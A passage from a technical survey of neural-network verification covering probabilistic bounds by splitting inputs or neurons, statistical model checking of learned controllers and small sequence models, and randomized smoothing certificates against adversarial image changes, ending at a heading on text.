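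The rest of the uncertainty lies along the edge of the failure set, and reducing it can take a lot of computation. Halving the width of the undecided pieces roughly halves the gap between the two bounds, but with d inputs it can leave about 2^(d−1) times as many pieces along the edge. That is twice as many for two inputs, 16 times as many for five, and about 500 million times as many for thirty. Shrinking the gap from 10% to 10^-6 takes about 17 halvings, which for five inputs could multiply the number of pieces by 2^68. If a network's output stays well clear of the safety limit, there is no such edge, and the upper bound can fall to zero, which proves the universal claim.

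### Cutting up the input space

Boetius and colleagues use CROWN for the bounds and process many pieces in parallel. Their method handles any distribution for which the probability of a box has a simple formula. With an extra linear layer, it also handles correlated Gaussian inputs. It can also combine several probabilities, which they use to test, for example, whether a network approves disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones.

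They prove that the bounds are always valid and that the method eventually reaches an answer unless the true value lies exactly on the threshold. The termination proof does not cover the splitting rule they used in the experiments, but a variant it does cover performed about as well. They also ignore floating-point rounding when they add up probabilities, so the computed bounds are not quite certain.

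On a fairness benchmark with two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons, the method took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for an earlier tool called FairSquare. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, it took an average of 21 seconds on a desktop without a graphics card, compared with a reported 33 minutes for SpaceScanner on faster hardware. In the hardest benchmark, networks of up to 10,000 neurons predict income from one to eight inputs, and the method solved seven of the eight instances within an hour. Evidently it can handle a fairly wide network as long as there are few inputs.

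*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that chooses the cuts more carefully. The method runs the network on random inputs and favours those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree to these points to generate boxes that follow the edge of the failure set. CROWN checks each box, and those it can prove entirely safe or entirely unsafe are called "probabilistic hulls". The random inputs affect only where the method cuts, so an unlucky sample slows it down without making the bounds wrong.

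They tested nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. After one to six and a half minutes, the gap between the bounds was 1.5% to 7.6%. ProbStar, an earlier tool limited to ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6% to 12% and took longer on every network. A basic form of branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any network. It always cut the longest side of a box, so this result is weak evidence about the stronger version by Boetius and colleagues.

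The gaps are still very large compared with the tolerances that matter for safety. In the best case, the method proved that the network is safe with probability at least 98.47%, so the failure probability could still be as high as 1.53%, about 15,000 times the 10^-6 tolerance. The gaps are large partly because the method stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 10^-5, however many undecided boxes remained. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons, the gap ranged from 8% to 65%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

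### Splitting neurons instead

For image classifiers, cutting up the input space is infeasible because even a small image has hundreds of pixels, so Wang and Tsiotras split on whether a ReLU is active. In the two-input network, if x1 + x2 is below 8, then a is zero and y is at least 4.5, so everything on that side is safe. Splitting the other side on the sign of x1 − x2 leaves two pieces on which the network is linear, and the exact failure probability of 7.2% follows from the areas of two triangles. The number of splits depends on how many ReLUs can switch within the region, and most can't switch when the region contains only small perturbations of an image.

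They compared this approach with the input-cutting method of Boetius and colleagues on problems adapted from VNN-COMP 2025, with a two-minute limit per problem. The table gives the share of problems each approach settled, using the better of the two neuron-splitting versions.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Cutting inputs | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
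| safeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

The drawback is that the pieces are polytopes, shapes bounded by slanted planes, rather than boxes, and computing the volume of a polytope exactly is itself #P-hard. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is exact if the probabilities of the pieces are exact, but in their experiments they estimate each probability from 100,000 random draws. The results are therefore statistical, with a confidence above 99.99% in nearly every case.

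The tested claims were also weak, requiring the network to satisfy the property with probability at least 95%, a failure tolerance of 5%. Plain sampling supports the same claim with 99.99% confidence after 180 draws without a failure. The approach would be more valuable with exact probabilities and a tolerance too small to test by sampling, but the experiments do not cover that case.

Network size also limits these methods. On CIFAR-100, the experiments included only the medium-sized networks because the larger ones did not fit in the graphics card's memory. They excluded other benchmarks for the same reason or because the networks contained unsupported layers. None of these methods has produced bounds for a large language model.

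### Preimage bounds

The preimage of an output property is the set of all inputs on which the property holds. A list of boxes inside the preimage does not depend on the reference distribution, so if the distribution changes, the tester only has to add up the probabilities of the same boxes under the new one.

An exact method computed preimages for VCAS, a family of small collision-avoidance networks, but it needed 131 pieces and about 1 hour 45 minutes on average. PREMAP, which returns only boxes it has proved correct, covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 boxes in 13 seconds. The decision-tree method of Marzari and colleagues covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, also with 15 boxes, but its guarantee is statistical. The exact method could not handle the larger control networks.

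Besides limiting the errors inside each box, Marzari and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much of the preimage their method finds. If the preimage consists of boxes that are at least k grid cells wide in every direction, then with enough samples the method very probably finds at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^N of it, where N is the number of inputs. For k = 10, this bound is 64% with two inputs and 11% with ten.

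The number of samples the theorem requires also grows exponentially with N. At the experiments' settings, it requires more than 1.4 million samples with two inputs and more than 46 billion with five, but the experiments used 20,000. The reported coverage therefore comes from measurement on a separate sample. The assumption about boxes is also restrictive. Even the two-input network violates it, because one side of its failure set is slanted.

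To prove the relaxed claim with certainty in this way, the boxes would have to cover all but a fraction ε of the input probability, or all but a millionth at a tolerance of 10^-6. Even on VCAS, PREMAP's boxes missed about 9% of the preimage.

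## Statistical model checking of systems that act over time

A controller acts many times, and each action affects which inputs it receives next, so a low failure probability on single inputs is not enough to make a whole run safe. A driving policy that steers badly on one input in a million is still dangerous if its steering tends to lead it to that input. The tester therefore has to examine complete runs, from a starting state to a time limit. The failure probability p is then the probability that a run violates the property, and the reference distribution covers everything random in the run, such as the starting state, sensor noise and slippery roads.

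### Calculating and simulating

Model checking is a method for verifying systems that move from state to state. An engineer describes the states and the possible transitions, and writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "within 100 steps". A program checks whether the property holds for everything the system can do. The main obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with each added component. A system with 64 bits of memory can have as many states as the 64-bit model has inputs.

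Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each transition and calculates the probability that the property holds. Suppose a vehicle is either clear of obstacles, close to one, or has collided. At each step, a clear vehicle comes close to an obstacle with probability 0.01, and a close one collides with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets clear. Let c_k and d_k be the probabilities of a collision within k steps, starting from "clear" and from "close". Then

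c_k = 0.99·c_(k−1) + 0.01·d_(k−1) and d_k = 0.9·c_(k−1) + 0.1,

with c_0 = d_0 = 0. For a vehicle that starts clear, the probability of a collision is 0.1% within two steps and 9.4% within 100.

This calculation needs one number per state, so it is impossible for very large systems. Statistical model checking instead simulates many runs, checks each one against the property, and estimates p from the share that fail. It keeps only the current state in memory. *Statistical verification of learning-based cyber-physical systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) uses it for physical systems with neural controllers because exhaustive search scales poorly. The property usually needs a time limit, because no finite simulation can show that a vehicle will never crash.

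Each run is one independent draw, so the zero-failure bound and the other fixed-size tests apply unchanged. But a tester can often save runs by deciding after each one whether to continue.

### The sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for inspecting manufactured goods. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons applied it to model checking in 2002.

The tester picks two values, p0 and p1, and counts a system as good if p ≤ p0 and as bad if p ≥ p1. The range between them is the indifference zone, where either verdict is acceptable. This supplies the leeway without which the question would be as hard as counting failures exactly. The tester also sets two error rates: α for rejecting a good system and β for accepting a bad one. After n runs with k failures, the likelihood ratio is

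R = (p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n−k).

The likelihood ratio R measures how many times more probable the results so far are if p = p1 than if p = p0. The tester accepts the system once R falls to β/(1 − α), rejects it once R reaches (1 − β)/α, and otherwise simulates another run.

With p0 = 0.001, p1 = 0.002 and error rates of 1%, the two thresholds are 1/99 and 99. Each safe run multiplies R by 0.998/0.999, which lowers its logarithm by about 0.0010015. Without any failures, the test therefore accepts after ln(99)/0.0010015 ≈ 4,589 runs. Each failure doubles R and postpones acceptance by about 693 runs. Seven failures within the first 263 runs would end the test with a rejection.

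The test averages about 15,000 runs if p is exactly 0.001 and about 12,000 if it is exactly 0.002. It takes longest inside the indifference zone, averaging a little over 30,000 runs at around p = 0.0014. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 32,000 runs whatever p is. The zero-failure test would need only 2,300 runs to rule out p ≥ 0.002, but it would also reject 90% of systems with p = 0.001.

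Wald's thresholds are approximate, so the true error rates here could be as high as 1/99 instead of 1/100. A more serious error can arise when many machines run simulations in parallel. Crashes end runs early, so the first results to arrive contain too many failures. To avoid this, the tester has to process the runs in the order they started.

### A neural driver on a racetrack

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) tested neural networks that drive a car in Racetrack, a simple planning benchmark. The car moves on a grid and has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the network receives 15 numbers, including the car's position, its velocity and its distance from the walls, and picks one of nine accelerations. One time in five, the road is slippery and the acceleration has no effect. The simulator uses only the action the network picks,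 so the method works with any architecture. The tested networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

For each cell of three maps, Gros and colleagues estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. This probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest map, but above 0.5 on large parts of the other two. Up to about one in twenty of the estimates could be off by more than 0.01, which hardly matters for differences this large.

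The test also found faults that the networks' training scores did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes on the largest map, the average score rose slightly, but in one area near the start the probability of reaching the goal fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped map, a network trained only from the starting line had learned one route to the goal and could not drive the other. Starting training runs from random places fixed this.

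In a later scaling study, they divided the largest map into finer cells, up to almost 150 million states. Runs took longer, but the number of runs needed per starting cell hardly grew. That number depended more on the quality of the network, because a network that almost always crashes or almost always succeeds needs fewer runs than one for which both outcomes are common.

### A guarantee for every starting state

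Aircraft altitudes and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can simulate every starting state of an encounter. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, used probabilistic model checking to cover all of these states for a collision-avoidance system loosely based on ACAS X. (The lead author is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) The paper's claim has the form "for all x, for most d", where x is the starting state and d is the random behaviour of the two aircraft.

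They divided the states into cells and used a neural network verifier to list every advisory the network might give somewhere in each cell. The calculation then works backwards in time, as in the vehicle example, but with pessimistic assumptions. It uses the most dangerous advisory possible in each cell and, if a manoeuvre could lead to several cells, the one with the highest collision probability. The result is an upper bound on the collision probability for every state in the cell.

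In the encounter model, the pilot responds one second late and accelerates against the advisory 20% of the time, while the intruder accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 6.05% from every starting state, and below 4.73% if both aircraft start in level flight. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

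A bound of 6% is weak, though it applies to the worst starting state and a deliberately unreliable pilot. The pessimistic assumptions account for part of the 6%. In a simplified version with a fixed intruder speed, the bound was 100% with the initial cells and fell to 2.7% as Katz and colleagues split the critical cells. The networks have only four inputs. Like other methods that divide the input space, this one would not work for a controller that receives camera images.

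### Unrolling a sequence model

A language model also acts over time. Its state is the text so far, and its weights determine the exact probability of every possible next token, so the tester needs no separate model of an environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) uses these probabilities to calculate how likely small GPT-2 models are to fail.

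The full tree of possible outputs is too large to explore, so the method drops tokens with a probability below 0.5%, paths whose total probability falls below 10^-4, and paths that have not finished after 20 tokens. If the remaining outputs that have a property have total probability q, and the dropped branches have total probability r, the true probability of the property lies between q and q + r. The upper bound is the case where every dropped branch leads to an output with the property.

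One of their models plans the manufacturing steps for a part. The version trained on 70% of all possible parts gets every test part right when it always picks the most probable token. When it samples its tokens, it completes a well-formed plan with an average probability of at least 97.4%, based on the retained tree. None of the retained plans has its steps in the wrong order, so the average probability of a wrong order is at most 2.6%, the probability of the dropped branches. Lower cut-offs reduced the dropped share to about 1.9% but no further. For a version trained on 1% of the parts, the dropped share was 86%, so the bounds were almost useless.

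The method is better at proving that failures exist, because a single bad path in the tree is enough to prove one. An 87-million-parameter model that writes molecules as text produced finished but chemically invalid outputs for 181 of 200 prompts.

The dropped share is much larger for longer outputs. A 100-token reply in which every token has probability 0.9 has a probability of about 2.7 × 10^-5. This is already below the cut-off for a path, so the method would drop the reply even though it is very predictable.

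### When someone else can choose

All of these probabilities assume a fixed rule for every choice, including the tested agent's own. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) built exact models of trained agents in small games. In a climbing game, an agent that always took its most probable action never hit a falling object. When the same network sampled its actions from its output probabilities, it eventually hit one with probability 1. The property they checked had no time limit, so a small risk at each step may have been enough to make a collision certain.

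A bigger problem is that the system has no single failure probability when another driver, pilot or user can choose freely and nobody knows the probabilities of their choices. The failure probability p depends on that person's strategy, which is the rule that determines each choice from what has happened so far.

In the vehicle example, suppose the obstacle is another car whose driver may refuse to give way, which raises the collision probability at close range from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of a collision within 100 steps is still 9.4% if the driver always gives way, but 39% if the driver never does. The system is safe at tolerance ε only if the maximum of p over all the driver's possible strategies is at most ε. The relaxed claim therefore still contains a universal claim, that almost all runs are safe under every strategy.

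With an explicit model, probabilistic model checking can calculate this maximum without trying every strategy. It works backwards from the time limit and takes the worst choice in each state, so the work grows with the number of states rather than the number of strategies. Even 100 states with two choices each allow 2^100 strategies, or about 10^30, before counting those that also depend on the time left.

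The maximum can be much higher than a probability based on random behaviour. Katz and colleagues note that if the aircraft are allowed to move freely enough, some pattern of accelerations is likely to cause a collision. They assign probabilities to the accelerations so that the whole system is not judged unsafe because of one unlikely pattern. Their 6.05% is therefore no guarantee against an intruder who is trying to collide.

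Simulation needs a definite strategy for each run. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools choose at random. In the example with the other driver, random choices give a collision probability of 25.6%, well below the maximum of 39%.

D'Argenio and colleagues sample many strategies instead. Each strategy is a 32-bit number. At each choice, the program hashes that number together with the current state, and the output determines the action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the program doesn't need to store a table of actions. It simulates each strategy and calculates a confidence interval. As with repeated tests of a model, the allowed error δ has to cover all the strategies together, so each interval needs a higher confidence level than it would for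 a single strategy.

The highest failure probability among the sampled strategies is a lower bound on the maximum over all strategies. It gives no upper bound, because the worst strategy may be missing from the sample. D'Argenio and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of the approach. Training an adversary to cause failures may find worse strategies, but it gives no upper bound either.

Sampling can show that unsafe strategies are rare. If 3,000 random strategies are all known to be safe, then at 95% confidence at most one strategy in a thousand is unsafe. But suppose an attack needs the right choice at each of 40 points, with two options each time. An attacker who understands the system can make those choices deliberately, but only one random strategy in 2^40, about a trillion, makes them all. If each strategy is represented by a 32-bit number, sampling can reach only about 4.3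 billion strategies, and most likely none of them carries out the attack.

### Dependence on the simulator

Both the calculated and the simulated probabilities describe a model of the environment and may be wrong about the real one. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes that deep statistical model checking treats the network as a black box but needs a formal, executable model of the task. In Racetrack, the network receives the car's exact position and speed, and there is no other traffic. A real driving network receives camera images, so the simulator would also have to produce realistic images.

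Results can be sensitive to a single number in the model. When Gros and colleagues made the road slippery half the time instead of a fifth, the network's chance of reaching the goal on the largest map matched the best achievable chance only near the goal line. They computed the best achievable chance by probabilistic model checking, and the comparison showed that much of the shortfall came from the network and the rest was unavoidable on such a road.

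Small errors in the simulator also add up over a run. Suppose that at each step, the simulator's probability for any set of next states differs from the real one by at most η. Over T steps, the failure probability can then be wrong by as much as Tη. For a tolerance of 10^-6 over 100 steps, η has to be below 10^-8, and only observing the real system, not running more simulations, can reduce it. Ruling out an unmodelled event with a probability above 10^-8 per step takes about 300 million real steps without the event, or nine and a half years at one step per second.

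## Randomized smoothing and its certified radius

The methods so far weaken the universal claim by letting a small share of inputs or runs fail. Randomized smoothing still makes a claim about every perturbation up to a certain size. It replaces the model with a vote of the model's outputs on many noisy copies of each input, and no change to the input within that size can alter the result. Random noise defines the vote, and the tester has to estimate from samples how one-sided it is.

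Unlike a "yes" from PROVERO, a smoothing certificate rules out every attack within the certified radius, but it applies to the smoothed classifier's vote, not to the developer's original network.

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The base classifier f is the original model, which can be any program that assigns a class to an input. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to x + e, where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each number in the input, such as one colour value of a pixel in an image, gets independent noise.

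The guarantee concerns ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1 can move one value through its whole range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels and 150,528 colour values, so at σ = 0.5 the noise vector has a length of about 194, while the certified changes have a length of at most about 2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, suggest that the large random change drowns out the small adversarial one.

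Lecuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing as a provable defence, but their guarantee was smaller than it could have been. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support.

### The theorem

Suppose f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and gives every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_B is below p_A. Then g answers A at x and at every input closer to x than

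R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. R is the certified radius.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. If the other 10% of the votes are spread over many classes and p_B is 0.02, the radius rises to 0.83. The theorem requires no assumptions about f, so it applies to networks that are far too large for a complete verifier.

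### The proof

1. Fix a change v with length ‖v‖, and let s = ‖v‖/σ. The noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x + v form two identical Gaussian clouds whose centres are ‖v‖ apart. They differ only along the direction of v. Let t be the position along that direction, measured from x in units of σ. In the first cloud t has mean 0, in the second it has mean s, and in both its standard deviation is 1.

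2. A point at position t is exp(st − s²/2) times as likely in the second cloud as in the first. This density ratio grows with t.

3. All that is known about f is that its region for class A has probability at least p_A in the first cloud. Let H be the half-space of points with t ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A), which has probability exactly p_A. Any other candidate region has to make up for the parts of H it lacks with points outside H that are at least as probable in the first cloud. Every point outside H has a higher density ratio than every point inside, so the exchange can only increase the region's probability in the second cloud. H is therefore the worst case. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

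4. In the second cloud, H has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s). So f gives class A to noisy copies of x + v with at least this probability.

5. The same argument, with a half-space at the far end, shows that any other class has a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s).

6. Class A still wins if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s. That means s is less than half the difference between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), and multiplying by σ gives R.

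The worst case can occur: a linear classifier's region for class A is such a half-space, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing does not change any answers, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Other networks may be robust well beyond R, but the vote shares are not enough to establish this.

### The certification algorithm

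Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of x, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many get class A.
3. Calculate a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α. (This α plays the same role as δ in the zero-failure test.)
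4. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The last step uses the simplest upper bound on p_B, one minus the lower bound on p_A, which reduces the theorem's formula to a single term. Step 2 needs new copies because the first 100 draws were used to choose the candidate and would be biased in its favour. A wrong candidate usually just leads to an abstention.

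Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same class and α = 0.001. This is a zero-failure test in which any other class counts as a failure, so the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81, the radius is about 3.8σ. If 1,000 of the copies get another class, the lower bound falls to about 0.989 and the radius to about 2.3σ.

No result can be better than complete agreement, so the number of samples sets a ceiling on the radius.

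| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

This limit applies even to a classifier that ignores its input, whose true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and 5σ would take 24 million. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to use more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

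### What a certificate covers

A certificate at α = 0.001 means that, with 99.9% confidence, g gives the same answer at every input within R of this particular x. The confidence applies to each certificate separately.

A certified answer can still be wrong, because a classifier can be consistently mistaken about an image and all its neighbours. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys the base classifier f to save time has no guarantee.

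A deployed system cannot run g exactly either, so it takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues limit the chance of returning an answer other than g's to α, but they point out that an attacker can force frequent abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius. The system therefore needs a safe way to handle abstentions. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

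Each new input needs its own certificate. The certificate is useful even if someone may have altered the picture before the user received it, because g gives the original the same answer as long as it is within R of the received picture. A claim about inputs in general requires certifying a random sample of them. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, so their certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 has a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points.

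Finally, the certificate covers only changes of small ℓ2 length. Anderson and colleagues show a stop sign with stickers on it that people can still read easily but that can mislead a network. A sticker that covers 1,000 pixels and shifts each of their colour values by 100 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 21, many times larger than any radius in the ImageNet results. Rotating a picture slightly can also change many pixels at once. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotations, translations and changes to a small number of pixels. Each version covers only the kind of change it was designed for.

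All these certificates assume exact arithmetic and sound random numbers, which ordinary floating-point code does not provide, but sound implementations exist.

### Results on ImageNet

A base classifier trained only on clean pictures does badly on noisy ones, which makes p_A too low for a useful certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on pictures with added noise. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

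In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier. The theorem allows this because it holds for any f. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, so they have learned to remove noise of many strengths. Carlini and colleagues pick the step whose noise level matches σ and run the model once. They found that classifiers do better on the output of this single step than on the output of the full process. They argue that every further step adds new noise and so can only destroy information about the original picture.

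The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets.

| Radius | Training on noisy pictures, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The 2019 paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2. This must be a misprint, because 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level. The 44% comes from the comparison table by Carlini and colleagues and is consistent with σ = 1.

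Part of the improvement comes from a better classifier, which had also trained on extra data and reaches 88.6% on clean pictures without smoothing. At radius 3, the diffusion method fell behind the best earlier method, which reached 23.4%. This may be partly because Carlini and colleagues used a smaller sample of 10,000 noisy copies per picture. At σ = 1, a certificate of radius 3 then allows at most three copies to disagree. With 100,000 copies, about 100 could disagree, more than three times the rate.

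In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) fine-tune a large pretrained classifier, training a small number of added parameters so that it can classify noisy inputs without a denoiser. This requires training about a thousandth as many parameters as a diffusion denoiser does. They report a headline certified accuracy of over 61% on ImageNet, but without a radius, so it is hard to compare with the results in the table.

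### Results from 2025 and 2026

Using the same noise level σ for every input forces a compromise, because low noise gives good accuracy at small radii but large radii require high noise. Choosing σ separately for each input would avoid this, but an attacker might then alter the input in a way that changes σ, and the theorem would no longer apply.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with a second smoothed classifier whose classes are noise levels. This classifier picks σ for the input and has its own certified radius, within which its choice of σ cannot change. Inside that radius the main classifier uses constant noise, so the original theorem applies. The final radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add.

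On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies at radii from 0.5 to 1 that are 15.6% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than those of earlier methods with variable noise. On ImageNet, they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Running the second classifier adds about 60% more computation to inference.

The main alternative to randomized smoothing uses no randomness. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. The output scores therefore cannot change faster than the input, so the lead of the winning class gives a safe radius. Computing this radius takes only one run of the network, and the guarantee is certain. Earlier networks of this kind were small, but LipNeXt reaches two billion parameters.

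On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The diffusion method from 2022 reaches 54.3% and 77.1%, although it benefits from additional training data. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% at a radius of about 0.42 using synthetic training data, while Carlini and colleagues had certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. Smoothing thus remains well ahead on accuracy, and the reason to choose LipNeXt is that its certificates are certain and take little compute.

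### The cost of a vote

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary prediction with 100 copies. Denoisers add computing time. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and classifier together process 825 pictures per second, so a certificate with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

The amount of computation matters most for systems that have to certify inputs as they arrive. If a language model takes 50 milliseconds to classify a prompt, 100,000 runs one after another take 83 minutes. A system that certifies a test set in advance and then answers by a vote over a small number of runs does the full computation only once, but it has no certificate for the new inputs it receives.

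In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of these runs. They run the network once, approximate it by a linear function near the input and calculate how Gaussian noise would spread its output scores. They then fit a simple probability distribution to the result and draw the samples from that instead of from the network. This reduced the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold in their main experiments and made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices.

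Lin and colleagues present a theoretical justification for these certificates, but the confidence bound applies to draws from the fitted distribution. If that distribution overstates p_A, the certified radius is too large, and drawing more samples from the distribution does not correct this. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but smoothing uses larger noise. Without a bound on the approximation error, these certificates are weaker evidence than certificates from 100,000 runs of the network itself.

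### Small changes to every pixel

Much of the research on attacks instead measures the size of a change by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. Under a limit on this distance, an attacker may change every value in a picture, but each only slightly.

If all d values change by h, the change has ℓ2 length h√d. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore protects against changes of up to R/√d in every value. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers changes of only two-thirds of a level on the 255-level scale. A change of one full level in every value, which nobody would notice, requires a radius of 1.52. The diffusion method's certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is 38.1%. A change of eight levels in every value would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range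 from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might work better for other distances. Three papers from 2020 showed that for ℓ∞ the prospects are poor:

- Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius h for every base classifier must have a standard deviation proportional to at least h√d in almost all pixels, for a given lead of the winning class. For large pictures, the noise eventually hides the content.
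- Kumar and colleagues proved that for a broad class of noise distributions with independent values, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
- Yang and colleagues proved that a method that uses only the vote shares cannot get useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d.

These theorems do not rule out methods that use more information about the base classifier than how often it outputs each class. They also do not show that robust classifiers are impossible, since a classifier may be robust even if smoothing cannot prove it.

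It is less clear whether high dimension also limits the ℓ2 radius. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude that certificates shrink as 1/√d. They rely on a bound by Wu and colleagues, under which the ℓ2 radius for symmetric noise is below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share p_A of the noise. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ at any resolution. This limit shrinks with dimension only if σ does, as in the paper's illustration, which sets σ to 1/√d.

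Larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 picture to 56 × 56 averages blocks of 16 pixels, which reduces independent noise by a factor of four but leaves most of the content recognisable.

The method by Xia and colleagues is still useful. (It shares the name "dual randomized smoothing" with the unrelated method that chooses σ for each input.) It divides a picture into two interleaved halves, runs a classifier on noisy copies of each half and adds up the vote shares. The certified radius is

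R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A1) + Φ⁻¹(p_A2)),

where p_A1 and p_A2 are lower bounds on the vote shares for class A in the two halves. To change the answer, an attacker has to make changes to the halves whose lengths add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A1) + Φ⁻¹(p_A2)). The cheapest way is to split the total evenly, and since the halves share no pixels, the combined length is then the total divided by √2.

If both vote shares equal the p_A of ordinary smoothing, the radius is √2 times as large at the same noise level, but each classifier sees only half the pixels. With Gaussian training, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 48.4% to 52.0% at radius 0.5, and from 38.0% to 38.4% at radius 1. The gain is also a factor of √2 for changes to every pixel, but the certified ℓ∞ radius still shrinks as 1/√d.

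### From pictures to text

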